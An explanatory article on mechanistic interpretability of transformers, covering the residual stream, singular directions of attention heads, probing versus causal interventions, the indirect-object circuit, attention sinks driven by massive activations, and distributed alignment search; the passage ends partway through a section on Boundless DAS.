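# Localising causally relevant dimensions in transformer representations

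## What it means to localise a causally relevant dimension

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly updates a vector of numbers for each token. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, and can have tens of thousands in large models. A single computation inside the network, such as selecting which earlier word to copy, often depends on only a few directions in the space of these vectors.

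Localising a causally relevant dimension means finding a direction in a model's representation space and showing that the model's behaviour changes when a researcher alters the representation along it. A "dimension" here can be any direction, so in a space with 768 coordinates it may mix all of them. Several directions and all their linear combinations form a subspace. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand, in the hope of predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs and repairing its errors.

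### The residual stream

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token and its position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each one contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own output. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

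$$x = e + \sum_h o_h + \sum_\ell m_\ell$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The sum includes only the outputs computed so far. A component is anything that adds a term to this sum. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, the sum for one token has 157 terms: one from the embedding, 144 from heads and 12 from MLP layers.

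Later layers read the stream through linear maps, so a researcher can divide what a layer reads exactly among the components that wrote it. Each layer first rescales the vector, a step called layer normalisation, which analysts usually hold fixed. Components can write to different subspaces, which lets them pass separate information to different later components. That information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

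The architecture gives little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

### How a head reads and writes

An attention head does two jobs. For every token it decides which earlier tokens to attend to, and it then copies information from them. The token that attends is the destination token, and the token it attends to is the source token. Write $x_i$ for the destination's vector and $x_j$ for the source's. The head's attention score for the pair is

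$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$, the QK matrix, is the product of the head's query weights and key weights. The head divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64, its internal width) and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total. Scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. A second product of weights, the OV matrix, turns each source vector into the vector that the head would copy from it, and the head's output is the average of these, weighted by attention.

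Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64. The query weights reduce the destination's 768 numbers to 64, and the key weights do the same for the source. A head's attention can therefore depend on at most 64 directions of the destination and 64 of the source, and the parts of each vector at right angles to those directions have no effect on it. The OV matrix likewise reads from at most 64 directions and writes to at most 64. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) point out in *Talking Heads* that this low rank already shrinks the space in which one has to look for messages between heads.

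It does not say which of the 64 directions matter, or even which set of 64 axes to use, since infinitely many sets of axes span the same subspace. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, supplies one particular set. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which links one direction on one side to one direction on the other with a certain strength. For the QK matrix:

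$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. The strengths $s_k$, the singular values, are never negative. Each term has rank one, the lowest rank a matrix other than zero can have, and each pair $u_k, v_k$ is a pair of singular directions. Putting the sum into the score formula gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

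so the score is a sum of 64 products. A term contributes only if the destination has something along $u_k$ and the source has something along $v_k$. With a strength of 2 and components of 3 and 4, the term adds 24 to the score; if the source has nothing along $v_k$, it adds zero however large the destination's component is. GPT-2's heads also have constant bias terms, which Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, fold into the same formula by appending a 1 to every vector.

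The decomposition is exact and depends only on the weights. Only experiments can show whether a few of the 64 terms dominate on a real prompt and whether their directions mean anything.

### Features and superposition

Looking for directions makes sense only if the model stores information along directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis and usually taken to hold. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is a name". Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, or its own small subspace, and the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an engineering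 argument: a later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step, but would need several to unpack a feature stored in a more complicated form.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. The same work showed how a network can get round this limit. The researchers trained a tiny network to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. This is called superposition, and according to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), it becomes unavoidable once the number of represented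 features exceeds the number of dimensions. In high-dimensional spaces, many features can be stored this way with little interference, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Superposition causes interference between features. If two feature directions overlap, a head that reads one also picks up a little of the other, and a researcher who edits one disturbs both. Superposition also means that no single set of perpendicular axes, including the singular directions, can give every feature its own axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues said it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

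### Present in the vector, or used by the model

The oldest way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict it from the model's activations. If a linear probe succeeds, the feature is decodable and the probe's weights point along a direction that carries it. But the model may never use that direction. A probe has access to all 768 dimensions, and the information it finds could lie entirely in the 704 that a given head doesn't use.

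Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested the difference on BERT, an older language model that also uses 768-dimensional vectors. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In this version of the test, BERT was given the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy starts so high.

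| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

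Phrase starts and part of speech were both easy to decode, but deleting phrase starts did no harm, while deleting part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy by a third. Probe accuracy did not predict this difference. The dependency result is the least informative, although it looks the most dramatic, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions and random deletion did nearly as much damage. The phrase-start result is also limited, because the procedure deleted the information at the top of the network, and earlier layers may already have used it.

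Information can also affect a model's output where a probe decodes it only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, a probe only weakly decoded the total count from the vectors of object patches, but moving one of these vectors from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate, but the same swap did not change the answer.

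More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested causal relevance at the level of directions. The researchers took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction into entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a large learned set of directions of which only a few are active at once. Deleting entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number of entries that mattered only to the probe flipped it on 6%, and deleting random entries flipped it on 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested on the other half, so the probe's own directions give some guidance about what affects the model's answer, but only weak guidance.

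### Patching, ablation and causal tracing

Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention. Patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. Ablation removes a value by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. Zeroing can disrupt computations unrelated to the feature under study, because zero may be a value the model never produces and later components may rely on the average as a constant.

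Ablation and patching also test different things. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, note that an ablation can remove a behaviour merely by disrupting the model, without shifting it towards another answer in a controlled way. A patch can also change the answer at a component whose ablation would leave the behaviour intact because other components preserve it. Li et al. therefore score both removal and recovery when choosing heads.

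An influential early use of patching in language models was the causal tracing of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small, retrieves a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. The method has three steps:

1. Corrupt: run the prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer reliably answers "Seattle".
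2. Restore: run the corrupted prompt again, but at one token and one layer put back the residual-stream vector from a normal run.
3. Measure: record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns, and repeat for every token and layer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. To compare MLP and attention layers, Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of only one kind at that token, across ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

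Each restoration, though, put back at least one whole vector, which in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers. The result identifies a token and a layer or band of layers. Within the vector, one direction or several hundred could have carried the fact, and the restoration also put back other information, such as grammar or position.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the work on finding the directions uses one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The task suits experiments because the right answer and the obvious wrong answer are each a single token, and researchers can generate thousands of variants by changing names and places. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)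 reports that the right name is the model's most likely next token about 80% of the time.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model does it. They measured performance by the difference between the logits of the two names, a logit being the number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Working backwards from the output, they used a refinement called path patching: they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to one chosen later part of the model. If the logit difference fell, that route mattered. The result was a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out the task. Its main heads do the following (head 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero):

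- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the last token of the prompt. They attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on in a form that steers later heads away from that name.
- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the last token. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

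The inhibition heads transmit the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the greater effect. The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it is ablated, but it is not a complete account. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 logits, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

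### When later heads compensate

In one experiment, researchers ablated all the name-mover heads at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had not previously copied the name had started to do so.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled that out as the general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of that model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

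Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the ablation of a single head, across several model families and on ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. This effect involves no spare head and may account for around 30% of the repair. In the IOI case, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit of the name that the name-movers copy, and do so less when the name-movers are ablated.

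If removing a direction barely changes the model's answer, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not use the direction, or it may use it but have other components that compensate for its removal. The amount of compensation varies widely from prompt to prompt, so no standard correction exists. One partial remedy is to measure the effect close to the intervention, for example on the attention score of the next head that reads the direction, before the rest of the network can compensate.

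### The search problem

The IOI circuit shows that head 8.6 influences where head 9.9 attends, but not what signal passes between them. Head 8.6 writes into a 64-dimensional subspace, and head 9.9 reads from another. The signal is the part of head 8.6's output that lies in the directions head 9.9 uses. Checking whether the subspaces overlap is not enough to identify it, because most earlier heads write at least something into the subspace that a later head reads, as Franco and Crovella observe, and most of what they write there is irrelevant to the task.

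A researcher also cannot test every possible subspace, because a 768-dimensional space contains infinitely many subspaces of every dimension from 1 to 767. Restricting the search to the original coordinates makes it finite but still impractical. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten of the 768 coordinates, and each choice would need its own patching experiment on many prompts.

Every method needs a way to propose candidate dimensions before testing them. It can pick the coordinates with unusually large values, or train a rotation of the space until some of the new axes control the behaviour. It can also compare inputs that differ in one respect and keep the directions along which their vectors differ, or learn a sparse dictionary from millions of activations. Another option is to use the singular directions of a head's weights, which narrows the candidates for that head's attention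 to 64 pairs without running any prompts.

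## The few coordinates behind the attention sink

In many transformers, most heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this the attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that tokens in the second half of 40-token texts gave the first token 56% of their attention on average, over all heads in layers 3 to 10. Evenly spread attention would have given it about 3%. The sink is the simplest case of localisation, because some of the dimensions that matter are single coordinates.

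The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Heads also take little from it. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) multiplied each attention weight by the relative length of the copied vector and by how well that vector lines up with the output. By this measure, the first token contributed very little in Llama 3.1 8B, despite its large attention weights. The vector heads copied from it tended to point against those from other tokens, so it partly cancelled them.

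### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream whose magnitude is above 100 and above roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates per token, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. Massive activations occurred only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, so a short text has at most four among about 40,000 values. In LLaMA2-13B, they occurred in coordinates 2100 and 4743, only at the first token.

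The massive activations appear abruptly, in the second layer of the 7B model and the fourth layer of the 13B model, and stay almost constant until the last few layers. After they appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions that engineers had already found when compressing models. Outlier dimensions are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of them in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none coincided with a massive activation.

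Normalisation explains how two coordinates can dominate what a head reads. Before each attention layer, LLaMA2 divides a token's vector by its root mean square:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

In LLaMA2-7B the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507. With $d = 4096$, these two values alone make the divisor about 46. After the division they are 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Later heads therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the original token was, with two large entries and the rest near zero.

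To test whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, at the layer where they first appear. They then measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 5, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

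| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, meaning that the model needs them but their values do not depend on the input.

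### What zeroing and averaging can show

Some of the damage from zeroing these coordinates may occur because later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, so the result does not prove that the coordinates are important features. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which puts zero 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, zero is 87 standard deviations from the mean. Zeroing also shrinks the divisor in the normalisation, which makes every other coordinate of that token many times larger.

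Any activation can be written as its mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. Collapse after zeroing shows that the model depends on a constant of roughly the right size, but not that the coordinate carries information about the text. Mean ablation hardly changes a value that varies by about 5%, so the harmless result rules out an important role for the variation but does not test the role of the constant.

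The two methods can therefore rank the same units differently. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drop in accuracy under each method. In five model families whose average activations are close to zero, the two sets of accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, replacing the value with the constant that minimises the model's loss.

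Damage from zeroing is also an unreliable sign of whether massive activations do anything. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral 7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B and from 30.42 to 30.57 in GPT-2. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models would be badly affected. GPT-2's massive activations help determine where most of its heads attend, even though zeroing them barely changes its perplexity.

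### The pathway in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how this happens in GPT-2 small. The model represents position with a learned vector for each place in the text, which it adds to the token's embedding. Each head also adds learned constants, or biases, to its queries and keys. With query weights $W_Q$, key weights $W_K$ and biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the attention score for destination $i$ and source $j$ has four terms:

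$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j + x_i^\top W_Q b_K + b_Q^\top W_K^\top x_j + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source token, so the softmax cancels them. The third depends only on the source token, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every destination, which is what a sink requires. It measures how much of the source token's vector lies along a single direction, $W_K b_Q$.

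In most of the deeper heads this term is far larger for the first token than for any other. The pathway that makes it large has four steps:

1. GPT-2 adds the position vector for the first position to the token's embedding.
2. The MLP in layer 0 turns this position vector into one with huge values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the average coordinate.
3. Later heads have key weights that read these coordinates strongly, and that turn them into a key pointing the same way as the head's query bias.
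4. The third term becomes large, and tokens throughout the text attend to the first position.

Step 2 is an approximation. Ran-Milo and colleagues estimated the MLP's contribution by passing the position vector through it alone. At the first position, the estimate had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the change that the position vector makes when a token embedding is also present. When they included the layer's attention and normalisation, the median similarity fell to 0.76.

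They then intervened on each part of the pathway, using 300 texts drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
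| Make the same swap along the raw position vectors | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's embedding, keeping its position vector | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights that read coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights that read three random coordinates | 56.3% | 100% |

The evidence is strongest for the position signal. Zeroing the token's embedding left the sink in place, but changing the token's position vector removed it. The two swaps show that later layers use the position signal after the MLP has transformed it, since exchanging the raw position directions in the MLP's output had almost no effect.

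The test of the three coordinates avoids the main problem with zeroing activations. It leaves the values in the residual stream, where normalisation and the MLPs still act on them, and removes only the weights through which attention reads them. The random control shows that the effect is specific to those coordinates. Even so, 65% of the sink survived. The three coordinates could still supply more than 35% of the score, because attention weight is not proportional to score. If the first token's scaled score is 6 higher than those of 19 equal competitors, it receives 96% of the attention, and halving that lead still leaves it 51%. But other parts of the first token's vector must also contribute, and Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify them.

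The pathway may also help explain Owen and colleagues' result for GPT-2. They zeroed the values at one layer, but later MLPs process the position signal in a similar, weaker way and may have restored part of what was removed. It is also possible that GPT-2 predicts text nearly as well with a weaker sink.

### The tail of the embedding spectrum

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, came to the attention sink by studying the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final vectors into logits, rather than by looking for large coordinates. He ordered the matrix's singular directions in the residual stream from the strongest direct effect on the logits to the weakest, and divided the 5,120 directions of LLaMA2-13B into 20 equal bands. He called signals in the last band, which contains 256 directions, "dark".

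Filtering out dark signals can harm the model's predictions, which suggests they are not just noise. Cancedda filtered the output of one MLP at a time, keeping more and more bands of directions, starting with those that affect the logits most. For the MLP in layer 3 (the fourth layer), the model's loss stayed high until he also kept the 5% of directions that affect the logits least. This MLP writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw coordinates 2100 and 4743 jump in the same layer, so the two analyses appear to describe the same event in different sets of axes.

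To find out what the dark signals do, he took the part of the residual stream that the filter would have removed and swapped it with the corresponding part from another text, at the same layer and position. LLaMA2 places a beginning-of-sequence marker before every text. This token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text, and the swap left it intact while disturbing all the others. The sharp dependence on the last band disappeared under the swap but came back when he filtered the first token alone. The swap also uses values that the model itself produced, so each of them lies within its normal range.

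A filter that spared the dark band could remove much more. When Cancedda suppressed 25% of the directions after layer 12 but kept the last band, the average loss per token rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The spectrum also shows that this large vector lies mostly in directions that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output, which may explain why it does not disrupt the model's predictions.

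### Models with rotary position encoding

GPT-2's pathway cannot work unchanged in most newer models. Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between tokens. These models add no position vector to the residual stream for an MLP to amplify, and Llama also has no query biases.

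Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that these models reach the same result by another route. The first token attends only to itself, so early attention layers apply a fixed linear map to it, whatever the rest of the text contains. In Llama 2 7B this moves its vector towards a trigger direction $s$ of an early MLP. The MLP's output in each affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

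$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \hat{x})^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Because the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, they jump together and in fixed proportions. Normalisation then produces the nearly constant vector described earlier, and key weights map it into a subspace of often only one or two dimensions. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this subspace than to the keys of other tokens. In all seven Llama and Qwen models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced the large values when placed first. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, likewise traced the values in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, after which the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every input.

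The later part of the GPT-2 account therefore holds, in that an MLP writes a few huge coordinates at the first token and key weights read them. The source of the signal differs, and studies disagree on whether it is the position or the token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first-position sink to the structure of causal attention alone, with no need for meaningful content. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved the beginning-of-sequence marker to the ninth position in Llama 3.2 1B. The strongest head for that position gave it 92% of its attention on average, although the first position still drew up to 59%. With a random uncommon word in first place instead of the marker, the first position's share fell below 5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary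 test, unless the large values can occur without a strong sink or the smaller model works differently.

A trained model can depend on massive activations for its attention sink, even though a model trained differently can form a sink without them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B writes at the first token. Before the change, 85 to 100% of heads gave that token at least 30% of their attention on average; afterwards none did. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation, and one variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 while the share of attention sinks rose from 46% to 61% and perplexity hardly changed.

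Smaller experiments in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also separate massive activations from the attention sink. Two architectural changes cut massive activations by half or more without shrinking the sink. Changing the training objective did shrink it. Models trained to predict every token put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9% for models trained only to answer a final question.

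### Why single coordinates suffice here

The signal surprisingly lines up with the standard axes, even though the residual stream has no privileged basis. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts each weight separately and so does not treat all directions alike, which may explain the alignment.

The signal is also unusually simple. It is nearly constant, and heads need little information from it beyond which token carries it. Its large size makes it easy to find, but also causes normalisation to suppress almost everything else in the token's vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models put massive activations on the first token because it is the only one used in every prediction, and on punctuation because little meaning is lost there. A massive activation on a name or a verb later in the text could suppress information that later heads need.

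Even for the attention sink, individual coordinates describe only the middle of the pathway. The trigger in Llama 2 7B is a direction, and so is $W_K b_Q$, which GPT-2's heads use to read the result. An ordinary feature shares its token's vector with many others of similar magnitude, so looking for the largest coordinates will not find it. The search has to cover directions that mix many coordinates.

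## Learned subspaces and the dispute over patching them

An optimiser can search among directions that mix many coordinates if a researcher can specify in advance what the right direction should do. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method based on this idea, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following and picks one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as whether two objects are the same. The optimiser then looks for a subspace whose contents, when copied from one input to another, change the network's answer exactly as changing the variable would change the algorithm's answer.

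### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes a logical AND. Each of its two inputs is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden number mixes both of them:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network then adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. The hypothesis is that the network keeps the two inputs separate until this last step. The test uses (0, 1) as the base input, which the network is processing, and (1, 1) as the source input, which supplies the replacement value. Changing the first input from false to true should make the answer true. Swapping $h_1$ alone raises it from −0.34 to 0.60 but leaves $h_2$ at 0.94, so the result is −0.26, which still means false.

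Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap solves the problem, because the first rotated coordinate is then exactly $x_1$. Swapping that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28) and a result of 0.08, which means true. The network represents its inputs separately, but along directions that mix both hidden numbers.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it:

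1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network (a layer and a token) and a number of dimensions, $k$.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that place.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Let the network continue from the altered vector, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer when the variable takes its value from the source.
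5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions that the rotation picks out, the swap in step 3 amounts to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + V V^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

With one direction $v$, this changes the base vector's component along $v$ to match the source's and leaves every other dimension unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the dimensions outside every variable's subspace as a behavioural null space, which should not affect the output. The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y^*)$ for each pair, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability the patched network assigns to the algorithm's answer.

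The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A network can solve a task perfectly and still score no better than chance. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the algorithm and the network. A different algorithm may score equally well on the same network.

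Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer network that had learned to determine whether the objects in two pairs match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The scores below are for the network's first layer, which has 16 hidden values, and were measured on the same kind of swaps used to train the rotation. Chance is 50%.

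| Hypothesised variables | 1 dimension each | 2 dimensions each | 8 dimensions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches, and whether the right pair matches | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Which object comes first | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Without a rotation, groups of individual neurons reached at most 73% for the two-variable hypothesis. The perfect score came from dividing the whole layer between the two variables, so it is weak evidence about whether either variable needs only a few dimensions. The scores with one and two dimensions are better evidence.

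A perfect score also does not show what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the left pair to test whether it encoded the identity of the first object, and got 51% at best. The subspace therefore seems to encode the relation rather than the objects. They repeated the test on a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100% for the relation between the two words, but this time the second rotation split the subspace into the identities of the words with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace that appeared to encode the relation therefore encoded both words.

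### Price tagging in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions. Trying every option for a vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 training runs at each layer and token. Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed the need for this search in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with Boundless DAS, which they applied to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Until then, researchers had used such methods only on small models trained for single tasks.

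Boundless DAS gives each variable a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates and learns where the block starts and ends. For boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, coordinate $i$ has the weight

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. The patched coordinate takes a share $M_i$ of its value from the source and the rest from the base. A large $\beta$ makes the edges of the block soft, so that gradient descent can move them. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, and for the final test each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

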